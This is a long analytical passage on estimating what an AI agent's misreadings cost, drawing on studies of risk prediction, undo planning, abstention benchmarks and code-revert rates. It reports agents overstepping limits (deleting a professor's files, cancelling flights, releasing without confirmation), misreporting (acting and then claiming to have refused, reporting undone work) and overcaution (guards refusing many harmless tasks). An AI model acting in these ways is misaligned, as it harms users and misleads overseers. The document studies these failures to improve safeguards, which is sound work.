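The formula multiplies the harm per hour by the average time an error lasts. This works if harmful errors take no longer to notice than harmless ones, but users of agents expect them to take longer. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) identified 23 types of failure from Reddit posts and wrote short scenarios for each. They then asked 73 experienced users to each rate five types on how serious the failure was and how easy it would be to notice.

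Across the 23 types, those that users thought more severe tended to be harder to notice (the rank correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean that the two orders were exactly reversed). The types that users thought both severe and hard to notice included getting round security controls, taking consequential actions without asking, and reporting work that the agent hadn't done. Needless requests for permission were at the low end of the severity scale, and they are easy to notice because they interrupt the user.

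These ratings are opinions about scenarios, from 14 to 17 people per failure type, not measurements of how long users took to notice errors. Raters may also have judged a failure severe because it would stay hidden, so the ratings for severity and ease of noticing may not be independent. People who had experienced a failure rated it less severe than did people who hadn't. They also rated it easier to notice than did people who found it plausible but hadn't experienced it. People without the experience may be exaggerating, or the differences may arise because people can only report having experienced failures they noticed.

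If the link is real, multiplying averages gives the wrong answer. Consider two equally likely errors:

| | Harm per hour | Hours until noticed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor error | $1 | 1 | $1 |
| Serious error | $10 | 10 | $100 |
| Average | $5.50 | 5.5 | $50.50 |

The true average loss is $50.50. Multiplying the average harm rate by the average noticing time gives 5.5 × 5.5, or $30.25, which leaves out 40% of the loss. The missing $20.25 is the covariance of the two quantities:

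E[r·T] = E[r]·E[T] + Cov(r, T)

If the serious error were instead the one that people noticed within an hour, both errors would cost $10 and the product of the averages would be three times too high. An obvious failure, such as a website going down, may well follow that pattern. So whether the adjustment raises or lowers the estimate depends on the kinds of error an agent makes.

Multiplying averages can also give the wrong figure for the lasting loss. Suppose half of an agent's errors would each leave a loss of $100 if not undone in time, and users miss the undo window for 10% of them. The other half would each leave a loss of $1,000, and users miss the window for 50% of them. The average lasting loss per error is $255, but multiplying the average loss of $550 by the average miss rate of 30% gives only $165.

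The remedy is to estimate each kind of error separately and average the results at the end. For a misread request, this means estimating a harm rate and a noticing time for each wrong reading before weighting the results. For example, if "cancel my subscription" could refer to a music service or a backup service, the user will probably notice a mistaken music cancellation the same day but may not notice a mistaken backup cancellation until a disk fails.

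Users' memories are a weak source of data on how soon they notice errors. When Mittal and colleagues asked participants to recall a failure without any prompt, only 36 of the 73 described a specific one that fitted the definition, and these failures covered 14 of the 23 types. After participants read the scenarios, at least one recognised each type from experience. Users also can't recall errors they never noticed. Researchers can count these missed errors if they plant known errors, as Dissanayake and colleagues did.

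### Acting first and relying on a correction

Quick, cheap corrections can make a question unnecessary, which is why REVOIR, the assistant built by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, allows for them when it values acting:

**V_act(s, b) = R_act(s, b) + E[VoI(s, b, a) − C(m)]**

Here s is the current situation, including the conversation so far, b is the assistant's set of beliefs about what the user meant, a is the action, and m is the user's correction. R_act is the expected reward from answering now, minus the cost to the user of reading the answer. VoI, the value of information, is the expected reward from acting again after the correction. C(m) is the cost to the user of writing the correction, and is separate from the error cost C. If the user accepts the first answer, the second term is zero.

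The assistant also needs the probability that the user will correct it. To save computation, it uses 1 minus the probability of its most likely reading. If that reading has a 70% probability, the assistant assumes a 30% chance of a correction. This assumes that the user corrects the answer whenever that reading is wrong.

Whether an assistant should ask or act can depend on whether the user will correct a wrong answer. Suppose, in a simplified example with invented values, that a request has two possible readings, with probabilities of 70% and 30%. A right answer is worth 1 to the user and a wrong one 0. A question or a correction subtracts 0.05 from that value and always leads to the right answer. Asking first is therefore worth 0.95. If a wrong answer would go uncorrected, acting on the likelier reading is worth only 0.70, so the assistant should ask. If the user will correct any wrong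 answer, acting is worth 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.95, or 0.985, so the assistant should act.

Let q be the chance that the user notices a wrong answer and corrects it. Acting is then worth 0.70 + 0.285q, which exceeds the 0.95 value of asking only when q is above about 88%. Participants in the aquarium researchers' final experiment caught 54% of wrong answers. At that rate, acting is worth about 0.85, so asking is clearly better. This estimate still favors acting, because it treats an uncorrected wrong answer as worthless but harmless.

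Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous questions, with and without the chance of a correction. They varied how many words the user would read or write per message before it counted as a cost. These are the averages per conversation for Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model:

| Word allowance | Questions, no corrections possible | Questions, corrections possible | Corrections | Questions and corrections together |
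|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 1.94 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.24 |
| Largest | 5.57 | 2.58 | 1.27 | 3.85 |

The number of questions fell by about half in both cases, and the answers were slightly better than before. The total demand on the user fell only with the larger allowance; with the smallest, corrections slightly outnumbered the questions they prevented. By comparison, a rule that kept asking until its uncertainty fell below a set level went from 3.86 questions to 9.91 when corrections became possible, because it did not account for what a correction could do.

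Real users might not supply those corrections. In the experiment, a language model simulated the users. After each answer, the software gave the simulated user the intended meaning and asked whether the answer matched it. That removes most of the delay in the first two stages, because the simulated user always looks at the result, has the intended meaning in mind and makes a judgement.

The simulated users accepted some wrong answers even when asked directly. In a check on 89 conversations, people who had read the intended meaning rejected 15 of the final answers, seven of which the simulated user had accepted. The simulated user had also rejected 10 answers that people found satisfactory. The sample of rejected answers is small, but it suggests that users may miss some mismatches even when asked. The people in this check were also asked directly, so their judgements don't show how often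 users would object without a prompt.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested inattentive users, who replied with phrases such as "Just go with your best guess" in 20% of clarification turns, and up to 90% in a further test. REVOIR's results held up well. But these tests covered unhelpful replies, and a user who doesn't notice an error gives no reply that would reveal it. The assistant's approximation can't account for that risk because it derives the chance of a correction only from the assistant's uncertainty, so it gives the same chance whether or not the user is reading the output.

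A more realistic estimate would multiply the chance that the agent is wrong by the chance that this user will notice this kind of error in time. It would also subtract the harm done before the user notices, which is close to zero for an answer on a screen but not for a deleted inbox. The value of the correction should also be lower, because users' objections often leave out the fact the agent needs to fix its mistake.

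## Estimating the cost before the agent acts

The formula for C needs figures that nobody can observe until after the action. Some are easy to estimate beforehand. A preview can count the affected items, a tool's label or declared hint suggests whether its effects are reversible, and users can set some utilities by hand. The rest have to be forecast, and researchers have tried four ways to do this.

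| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The proposed action and a description of its surroundings | A predicted consequence | The real surroundings differ from the simulated ones |
| Model judgment | The request, the action and often a screenshot | A rating | Models misjudge actions, and people disagree about the right rating |
| Computed reversibility | Rules for each tool and the current state of the records | A sequence of undo steps and a score | Rules are wrong or missing |
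| Usage records | Past tool calls | How common each kind of action is | Rare losses and missing context |

### Simulating the consequences

ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues released in 2023, was an early way to look for harmful actions without carrying them out. A language model simulated the tools. If an agent tried to transfer money, the model wrote the reply a bank's software might have given. The test requests left out important details, which the agent had to fill in or ask about. A second model then rated the risk of the agent's actions, taking into account how likely and how severe the harm would be.

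ToolEmu had 144 test cases and 311 emulated tools. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time, and that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified were valid real-world risks. If that share also applied to the safest agent, its true failure rate would be about 16%, plus any failures the rating model missed.

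The details of the user's world in an emulator are invented, so a test won't show that the address book contains two Sams unless someone thought to include them. Results also vary between tests. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four agent-safety benchmarks and found almost no agreement between the four rankings (Kendall's W was 0.10, where 1 means identical rankings). Some disagreement was likely because the benchmarks covered different risks, but a failure rate from one simulated setting is a poor guide to the failure rate in another.

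Newer systems learn to predict consequences from real outcomes. In *Software World Models*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied code changes that pass a program's own tests but break other programs that depend on it. They made a change in a test system, ran everything to see what broke, then restored the system and tried a different change. They then trained a language model on the results.

On unfamiliar artificial systems, the trained model scored an F1 of 0.571 at predicting what would break, compared with 0.431 for a method that followed known dependencies. F1 accounts for both missed breakages and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. Following dependencies worked better for direct connections, but the trained model found more of the failures that came through connections missing from the map of known dependencies.

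Repeated predictions also give a probability β that each dependent program will break. The agent should update a program in advance when

β > cost of the update / cost of leaving the program broken.

For their main experiment, Su and colleagues set the cost of an update at 0.05 and of a broken program at 0.25, which puts the threshold at 20%. But a more accurate forecast doesn't always lead to a better decision. How well the agent chose between changes depended more on ranking pairs of changes correctly than on the F1 score. When checks had a low cost, testing every dependent program could work better than predicting.

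*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to agents that operate phones. Its model describes the screen an action will probably lead to and labels the action safe or unsafe. The model correctly answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen, compared with 72.7% for GPT-5.1 and 83.2% for people. In a test on recorded phone tasks, half of them unsafe, it flagged 79.4% of the unsafe ones, but a third of its warnings were false.

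Agents can also make this kind of prediction in their own reasoning. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that learned to predict how software would respond and used its predictions to revise its plans. While repairing a mail server, it correctly predicted that changing the delivery routes wouldn't help because the server rejected unknown recipients first.

To estimate C, the agent has to compare the predicted result of an action with what the user would have wanted under each plausible reading of the request. Predicting whether the action will work isn't enough, because a payment to the wrong person produces the same "payment sent" screen as a payment to the right one.

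### Asking a model to rate the action

A simpler method is to ask a language model how serious an action is. Zhang, Schoop and colleagues tested this for phone apps in *From Interaction to Impact* (2025). With 12 specialists, they developed ten categories for describing an action. Four cover the user's intent and the effects on the interface, the user and other people. The other six cover whether the action can be reversed, what remains after it is reversed, what happens if it is repeated, how it depends on outside circumstances, whether the user can verify the result, and how long the effects last.

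Fifteen people then recorded themselves using apps to do things they would be uncomfortable leaving to an agent. Annotators sorted 209 of these recordings into three levels of impact: the agent could act alone, the agent should check first, or the user should do it personally.

The best of the five models, a version of GPT-4 that could see the screens, chose the right level 58.4% of the time with the help of the categories, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. Without them, its accuracy was 25.8%. Annotators had put 49.3% of the recordings in the middle level, so a program that always answered "check first" would have been right 49.3% of the time. The models often overrated the impact of minor actions. GPT-4, for example, gave the highest impact level to clearing a calculator history that was already empty.

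People found some of these judgments difficult too. Two annotators chose the same description of an action's reversibility only 55.5% of the time, so a model's score on that question depends partly on whose answer counted as correct. The annotators agreed on the level of impact 95% of the time, but they rated many ordinary browsing tasks, which probably made agreement easier. The levels also measure how much control people want, which can differ from the size of the loss. Someone might insist on writing a birthday message themselves even though a clumsy one from an agent would do little harm.

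GPT-4 is now an old model, but newer models have also made many errors. *WebGuard* (2025) reports that leading models predicted the outcomes of website actions with less than 60% accuracy and recognised less than 60% of high-risk actions. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 caught 58.8% of the unsafe phone tasks. None of these tests included the models released in autumn 2026, which may do better.

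Developers can make better use of imperfect risk ratings by checking them against known outcomes. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to estimate the risk of each action on a phone, then uses labelled examples to set a cutoff for acting that keeps harmful actions within a risk budget chosen by the user. Guarantees of this kind depend on new actions being similar to the labelled ones. They also limit only how often harm occurs, so an agent could stay within its budget and still make a ruinous payment.

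### Searching for a way back

*POLAR* tries to work out how to undo an action before the agent takes it. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) wrote rules describing how each tool's effects can be reversed. When an agent proposes a call that would change something, POLAR searches the rules for a sequence of steps that would restore the earlier state or compensate for the change, then scores each step.

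| What the rules say about the proposed call | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool reverses it exactly | w |
| It can reverse itself while some condition holds | w if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool makes up for it at a loss | w × (1 − loss weight) |
| It uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| It has an effect outside the system, such as sending an email | 0 |

Here w is the rule-writer's confidence in the rule, up to 1, and the loss weight represents costs such as a cancellation fee. With a confidence of 0.95 and a loss weight of 0.10, compensation scores 0.855. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the call if that score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence.

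The weakest-step rule works for deciding whether an undo exists, because one impossible step makes the whole sequence impossible. It doesn't measure the repair cost K. Ten steps that each have a $20 fee get the same score as one such step, but the repair costs $200 instead of $20.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. For the airline, four of the six models improved, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the retailer, five of the six did worse, with gpt-oss-120B's score falling from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately have wanted.

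The search itself may not have produced the airline gains. In a separate test, Kang and colleagues removed every type of rule except exact reversal. The airline had no exact reversals, so POLAR blocked nearly every change, yet the task score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 with all the rules. The scores also measure completed tasks, and nobody labelled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless.

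The main comparison included a language model that critiqued each proposed change in two stages. POLAR outscored this critic with all six models on the airline tasks, but the critic scored higher with five of the six in each of the other businesses. Many of the differences were small. An older version of the critic, which was not part of this comparison, could answer only "reversible" or "irreversible", which provides neither undo steps to inspect nor a figure for C. POLAR lists the undo steps, although it doesn't test whether they would work.

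### Learning from past tool calls

Records of earlier actions can show what agents do in practice. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude rated the risk of 998,481 tool calls from the company's customers on a scale from 1 (a mistake would have no consequences) to 10 (a mistake could cause substantial harm). Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, and 73% appeared to have some human involvement.

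A low rate per call can still add up over a long task. If irreversible calls were spread at random, a task with 50 calls would have a 33% chance of including at least one. But they probably cluster in certain kinds of work, such as customer service, so an estimate for a particular agent should use records of similar tasks. Nearly half the calls in the sample came from software engineering, and tasks with many calls counted more heavily than short ones.

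Claude rated each call using its surrounding context, but the researchers couldn't reconstruct whole tasks from the separate calls. They also couldn't tell whether some actions, such as financial trades, were real or simulated, and privacy rules prevented them from checking the underlying data by hand. Anthropic treats the scores as useful for comparing actions, not as precise measurements. Retrieving patient records had an average score of 4.4 and automated cryptocurrency trading 2.2, but an error with patient records isn't necessarily twice as harmful.

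These records can help an operator decide where to look for expensive mistakes, but they can't show the cost of a misreading because they don't include what the user meant or what happened afterwards.

### Whether agents hold back

An estimate is useful only if the agent acts on it. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In each pair, the agent should go ahead with one task. The other differs by one detail, such as a missing fact or contradictory instructions, and the agent should refuse or ask.

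The models acted correctly in 80.6% of tasks where they should have gone ahead but held back in only 59.1% of tasks where they should have stopped. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right for 59.5% of pairs. For ambiguous actions, the category closest to misreading, the average across models was about 39%.

The models were no more careful when more was at stake. They held back correctly in 58.5% of tasks that would have changed something, compared with 61.8% of tasks that only required a report. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

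Seven of the models cancelled a flight and only then pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where they should have held back, agents took the action and then claimed to have refused. Such a claim could lengthen the noticing time T, because a user who believes that nothing happened has no reason to check. The models date from May 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may be more careful. Until tests show that they are, having separate software compare the estimate with a limit is safer than relying on the agent to stop itself.

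### Multiplying ratings

Multiplying the ratings for several factors is an appealing but questionable way to combine them. Engineers do this in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method for ranking the ways a product or process might fail. They rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection (10 is the hardest to detect), then multiply the three ratings to set its priority.

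The ratings are ordinal, meaning that they put cases in order without fixing the distances between them. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 2, but it need not be five times as bad. Two failures with the same product can therefore have very different costs, as in this invented example:

| | Failure A | Failure B |
|---|---|---|
| Severity × occurrence × detection | 10 × 1 × 5 = 50 | 2 × 5 × 5 = 50 |
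| Loss if nobody catches it | $1,000,000 | $100 |
| Chance that it happens | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that nobody catches it | 50% | 50% |
| Expected loss | $50 | $0.50 |

Failure A is 100 times as costly as failure B. But if a severity of 10 meant $10,000 and a severity of 2 meant $1,000, the expected losses would be $0.50 for A and $5 for B, so B would be worse. The ratings would be the same in both cases, so their product can't even show which failure is worse.

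The solution is to convert each rating to a probability or an amount of money before multiplying. For an agent, severity roughly corresponds to the lasting loss L, and detection to P(T > W), the chance of noticing too late. C excludes occurrence because it is calculated on the assumption that the agent has already misread the request.

### Why a typical loss is a poor guide

Someone who tries to put a money value on a mistake will probably think of an ordinary one. Suppose that 90% of misreadings of a certain request cost $10, 9% cost $100 and 1% cost $50,000. The median loss is $10, but the mean is

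0.90 × $10 + 0.09 × $100 + 0.01 × $50,000 = $518.

C is the mean cost of acting on a misreading, and the rarest outcome accounts for $500 of it. If the agent has a 5% chance of misreading the request and a question costs $2, asking is worthwhile when C is above $40. An agent that used the median instead of the mean wouldn't ask, because it would estimate the expected loss from acting at $0.50 when it is actually $25.90.

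Records can give the same false reassurance. A log of 100 such misreadings has a 37% chance of containing no $50,000 loss, in which case the average loss would be only about $18. An estimator should therefore separately identify the worst plausible outcome and estimate its likelihood and cost. Incidents elsewhere or people who know the business may provide this information.

### Ranges and the price of being wrong

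Nobody will know the chance of a rare loss exactly, so it is more honest to give a range than a single figure. In the example above, suppose the chance of the severe loss is between 0.2% and 3%, and its size is between $20,000 and $100,000. If the ordinary losses still add $18, C is between $58 and $3,018. Although this range is very wide, all of it is above $40, so the agent should ask, and a better estimate is unnecessary.

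If a question costs $10 instead, asking is worthwhile only when C is above $200, which is inside the range. A sensitivity check can show which input needs more work, by changing one at a time and keeping the others at their original values:

| Input | Values tried | Resulting C |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the severe loss | 0.2% to 3% | $118 to $1,518 |
| Size of the severe loss | $20,000 to $100,000 | $218 to $1,018 |
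| Ordinary losses | Half to double | $509 to $536 |

Only the chance of the severe loss can take C below $200 by itself, so the estimator should investigate that first. Refining the estimates of ordinary losses would be a waste of time, although they are the easiest to measure. The check should also vary inputs together, because a severe loss that is both unlikely and fairly small gives the $58 at the bottom of the range.

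Cutoffs should also be tested at different values. When Kang and colleagues varied POLAR's loss weights for one model, the change in its average task score shifted by at most 0.053. But in a separate set of airline decisions where POLAR had found at least one possible undo, 36.6% had an undo that met the 0.80 cutoff, and only 17.6% had one that would have met a cutoff of 0.85.

Underestimating C can lose more than overestimating it, because an unnecessary question wastes at most its own cost, while the loss from failing to ask has no such limit. In the earlier example, a question costs $2 and the chance of a misreading is 5%. If C is really $10 and the agent estimates $518, it asks unnecessarily and wastes $1.50. If C is really $518 and the agent estimates $10, it doesn't ask and loses an extra $23.90 on average.

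This is a reason to search carefully for severe outcomes, but not to add a safety margin to C afterwards. The mean already gives large losses their full weight, so a margin would count them twice.

Overestimating does more harm when caution means refusing the task instead of asking a question. Yu and colleagues score their system by counting a harmful action as four times as bad as a needless refusal. The system roughly halved this weighted error total for an agent using Gemini 3.1. The published scores imply that harmful completions fell from 46% to 16% of risky tasks, while needless refusals rose from zero to 26% of harmless tasks.

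Risky tasks made up 60% of that benchmark, but they are probably much rarer in everyday use. If 1 task in 100 were risky, the system would prevent three harmful actions and refuse 257 harmless requests in every 1,000 tasks. It would be worth using only if a harmful action were at least 86 times as bad as refusing a harmless request.

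## Drafting text and editing code under version control

When an agent misreads a request to draft text, the user usually loses a few minutes. The immediate harm h₀ is zero because nothing has left the user's screen, and the repair cost K is the time it takes to read the wrong draft and ask again. Mistaken edits to code under version control can be almost as easy to repair, but only until other people start to rely on the code.

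### Misread drafts

A food bank manager asks an agent to draft a report telling a funder how many people the food bank helped last year. She means the number of different people, which was 900, but the agent counts visits and writes 4,000. She spots the mistake after four minutes of reading and spends another minute explaining what she meant. If her time is worth $60 an hour, the misreading costs $5. The time she spends reading the second draft doesn't count, because she would have had to read a correct first draft too.

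If a misreading costs $5, the agent has little reason to ask first. When answering a question takes a minute of the user's time, worth $1, asking is worthwhile only if the chance of a misreading is above 20%.

Misreading a request does more harm when the draft takes a long time to produce. If the funder's deadline is an hour away and each draft takes 40 minutes, a wrong first draft leaves the manager 20 minutes to write the report herself, and she could lose the grant. Waits that long are rare, at least in coding. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026), a study of logs from real coding sessions, found that Claude Code typically worked for about 20 seconds before returning to the user and worked for more than 55 minutes in only about one turn in a thousand.

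The largest losses come from wrong assumptions that the user adopts. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the manager misses the error and sends the funder the figure of 4,000, and that correcting it later costs $3,000 in work and lost goodwill. The error cost is then

0.98 × $5 + 0.02 × $3,000 = $64.90,

and asking becomes worthwhile when the chance of a misreading is above about 1.5%. The agent could also write "counting each visit separately" beside the figure, which would make the mistake easier to catch without a question.

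Coding logs roughly show how much people check and redo an agent's work before accepting it. Baumann and colleagues collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to share them. Developers kept 59.4% of the agent-written code in the versions they saved and discarded about 30%. Agents overwrote most of the rest. In the Claude Code sessions, users objected to the result after about 46% of their prompts, while the agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

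In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the saved code, every 100 saved lines took a median of 10.7 minutes and cost $2.71 in computing. When the developer and the agent shared the writing, the medians were 5.5 minutes and $0.92. At the higher rates, a misread request that produces 300 useless lines wastes about half an hour and $8. These estimates may be too high for a single attempt, because the medians already include ordinary false starts, but they leave out the developer's work before and after the session. The food bank's manager would probably recognise a wrong letter faster than a developer would recognise wrong code, so the figures are a better guide to long, technical drafts than to short ones.

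### A separate draft or a change to the original

Drafting text from a misread request does little harm because the original material remains untouched. But an agent that edits existing files directly can destroy work unrelated to the request.

In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages in an old set of lecture notes. He came back from lunch to find that Claude had deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law (Cross, 2026, *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*). A Russian news report, Говорит Москва's *Нейросеть Claude удалила годовые лекции профессора из Чикаго*, adds that he found a message from Claude admitting the error. The deletion therefore probably went unnoticed for no longer than his lunch. He later recovered the files through Dropbox, a file-sharing service, as Tom's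 Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* also reports.

Nobody has established that Claude misread the request. Cross writes that faulty file tools or overly broad permissions could also have been the cause. According to Cross, neither the model nor how it accessed the files is public. Whatever the cause, if Claude had been able to read the old notes but write only to a new folder, the worst result would have been a badly numbered copy, which Baude could have deleted.

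The recovery worked because Dropbox kept earlier versions of the files where Claude couldn't reach them. A service that only synced the computer with the cloud would have copied the deletion too. But version histories usually expire after a set period, which fixes the undo window W, and they don't contain anything the user wrote after the last upload. If Baude had been working offline, the restored notes would have lacked that morning's changes.

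### How a code change reaches users

Software developers keep earlier versions more systematically, using version-control software such as Git to record the history of a project's files. A developer edits a working copy, the files on their own computer. When the changes look right, the developer saves them as a commit, a snapshot with a short message describing the changes. Commits usually go on a separate branch, which leaves the main version unchanged.

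To add a branch to the main version, the developer opens a pull request, which shows colleagues the changed lines so they can comment, ask for corrections or approve. Merging combines the branch with the main version, and a release makes the new version available to users. If a merged change is wrong, a developer can revert it by adding a commit that reverses the earlier one, and both commits stay in the history.

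A developer at an online shop might ask an agent to "clear old orders from the account page", wanting the page to hide orders more than a year old. The agent might instead write a job that deletes those orders from the shop's database every night.

| Stage | Who may notice | What undoing it takes | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working copy | The developer | Discarding the edits | The developer |
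| Commit on a branch | The developer, on rereading the changes | Removing the commit or adding another | The developer and anyone sharing the branch |
| Pull request | A reviewer who knows why the shop keeps old orders | Correcting or closing the pull request | The developer and the reviewer |
| Merge | A colleague whose sales report uses old orders | A revert, plus changes to any later code that depends on the job | The whole team |
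| Release | Customers looking for a receipt | A revert, a new release and a backup of the orders | Customers, support staff and accountants |

Undoing a change in the working copy can take a single click. In the logs that Tang and colleagues studied, developers rarely made repairs themselves, but they did so most often when the agent had done more than they asked. Tang and colleagues suggest that clicking an undo button is easier than describing what to remove.

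Automated tests provide little protection against this kind of mistake. If the agent also writes the tests, they will probably check that the job deletes old orders, and the job will pass. A reviewer is more likely to catch the mistake, because the word "delete" appears in the changed lines and the reviewer may know that the accountants need those records. But a reviewer who hasn't seen the original request may assume that the developer wanted the deletion.

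Many changes written by agents get little or no outside review. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, cite a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no recorded human review. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) found that, among accepted changes meant to make software faster, the median time to merge was 0.03 hours, or about two minutes, for those written by agents and 2.65 hours for those written by people. Some developers may have checked the work before opening the pull request, but two minutes gives colleagues almost no chance to notice that the agent solved the wrong problem.

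The number of rejected pull requests is a poor measure of how many misreadings review catches. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that projects merged 71.48% of 33,596 pull requests from five agents, with rates from 43% for GitHub Copilot to 83% for OpenAI's Codex. Many of the rest had nothing wrong with them. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), most rejections came from the project's circumstances, such as another developer having already made the change. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) lists ambiguous or unmet requirements and changes to the wrong repository among reviewers' reasons. Those could well be misreadings, but reviewers cited problems with a fix's relevance more often.

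### What version control does not restore

Reverting the shop's change stops the nightly job but doesn't bring back the orders. Git restores only the files it tracks, to states that someone saved, and a project has effects beyond those files:

- Untracked and unsaved work. Git has no earlier version of a file that nobody added to it, or of edits that nobody committed. Developers often deliberately exclude large data files and local settings, so an agent told to "clean up the folder" can delete the only copy.
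- Database changes. The history contains the code that changed the data, but not the data. Recovering deleted orders takes a backup, and the shop may have to merge it with orders placed since.
- Published packages. Many developers publish their code for other projects to use. Withdrawing a faulty version doesn't remove it from computers that have already downloaded it.
- Leaked secrets. If an agent commits a password, a revert removes it from the current files but leaves it in the history. Erasing it from the history doesn't reach other people's copies either. The safe repair is to replace the password everywhere that uses it.
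- Automatic jobs. A merge can trigger software that updates a live website, emails customers or starts a billing run. A revert may trigger the same software again, but it can't recall the emails.

Gaps like these appear in the few severe cases that Tang and colleagues found. Damage to the code or the immediate task made up 76% of the damage that was easy to reverse, but only one of the 11 cases that were hard to reverse. Four of the 11 affected the wider project and five affected something outside it. In one case, an agent rewrote the Git history and deleted uncommitted work, and in another it completed a release without confirmation. Eleven cases are too few for precise percentages, but they suggest that an estimator should look for effects outside the tracked files before assigning a low repair cost to a code change.

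### How often developers repair merged changes

Researchers can follow agents' merged changes through a project's public history, but different ways of counting repairs give very different rates.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed 4,505 merged pull requests from five agents for 30 days. For 22.9% of them, someone later merged a fix that touched one of the same files. When people and a language model compared each pair, they found that only 4.5% of the original changes had introduced a problem that the later fix addressed. A person who checked the fixes the model had identified agreed with 90% of them, so the true figure among these pairs may be closer to 4.1%.

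*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) took the file that each pull request had changed most and searched the next 90 days of that file's commits for messages announcing a revert. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) calculated revert rates for individual commits. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 854,139 individual lines to see when anyone changed or deleted them.

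| What counts as a repair | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Verified fix within 30 days (Takerngsaksiri and colleagues) | 3.68% of pull requests | 2.34% |
| Revert message on the main file within 90 days (Kraishan) | 6.1% (Codex) to 14.5% (Devin) of pull requests | 11.5% |
| Reverted commits (Khosravani and Mockus) | 0.17% (Aider) to 1.38% (OpenHands) | 0.90% to 1.6%, depending on the projects |
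| Any change within 14 days (Rahman and colleagues) | 8.3% of lines from supervised agents, 12.0% from Devin | 9.6% of lines |

(The first row uses a shorter period in which both agents and people were active, so its rate for agents is below 4.5%.)

The rates for people range from about 1% to 11.5%, so much of the variation must come from the methods and the choice of projects. A pull request can contain several commits, which gives it more chances to need a revert. Kraishan's method could count the revert of someone else's change to the same file. Developers also edit working code to add features, so a changed line isn't necessarily a repair.

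The studies also disagree on whether agents' code needs more repair than people's. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, within the same projects, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' code as for people's. Kraishan found fewer reverts for Codex than for people, more for Devin and no clear difference for the other three agents. Rahman and colleagues showed that such comparisons can depend on statistical assumptions. When they treated every line as independent, developers changed Devin's lines sooner than people's in 15 of 22 analyses across projects. Only three of the 22 gave that result after they allowed for lines in the same project often changing together.

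The three pull-request datasets stop in mid-2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then, so the datasets' rates may be more out of date than their timing. Half of the fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues observed within 30 days were merged in the first week. These merge dates correspond to T + D, the time to notice a problem plus the time to correct it. If a team releases weekly and merges a change just after a release, this pattern implies that about half of the problems it fixes within a month would still reach users. A change merged the day before a release would leave far less time for a fix.

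How much developer time a repair takes depends on who writes the fix. The agent that made the original change also opened 69.6% of the pull requests that fixed it, which suggests that many repairs take less developer time than the error might imply. Rahman and colleagues found that people make most of the later changes to agents' code, but they also counted new features and routine updates. Whoever writes the fix, a developer still has to notice the problem, explain it and check the new work.

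### Why reverts undercount misreadings

If the shop's developer caught the mistake before committing, they would probably tell the agent to hide the orders instead of reverting anything, and the public history would contain only the corrected version. About 40% of the agent code in Baumann and colleagues' sessions never reached a commit, so it can't appear in a revert rate.

After a merge, a developer can correct a misreading without a revert by asking for the right feature. The resulting commit, with a message such as "keep old orders but hide them", looks like ordinary development. Kraishan acknowledges that searching commit messages misses silent rewrites. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also treat their own rates as minimums, because the rates exclude fixes in other files, fixes after 30 days and fixes included in another change.

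Misreadings that nobody notices don't appear. If the agent had hidden orders older than two years instead of one, the page would work and customers would have no reason to complain. Code that stays unchanged for months may still be wrong in a way nobody has looked for.

Developers also revert changes that had nothing to do with a misreading, for example because the code was slow, it conflicted with other work or they changed their minds. A revert rate therefore can't be converted directly into a rate of misreadings. It also doesn't show what share of misreadings people catch at each stage, which is needed to estimate C. A team could get those shares by recording when someone noticed each misreading and how long the correction took.

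### An estimate for one code change

Suppose the shop's records show that its team catches 80% of changes based on misread requests in review, 15% after merging and the remaining 5% after release. All the figures are invented.

| When the team catches it | Share | Cost each time | Contribution to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| In review | 80% | $30 | $24.00 |
| After merging | 15% | $150 | $22.50 |
| After release | 5% | $4,000 | $200.00 |
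| Total | 100% | | $246.50 |

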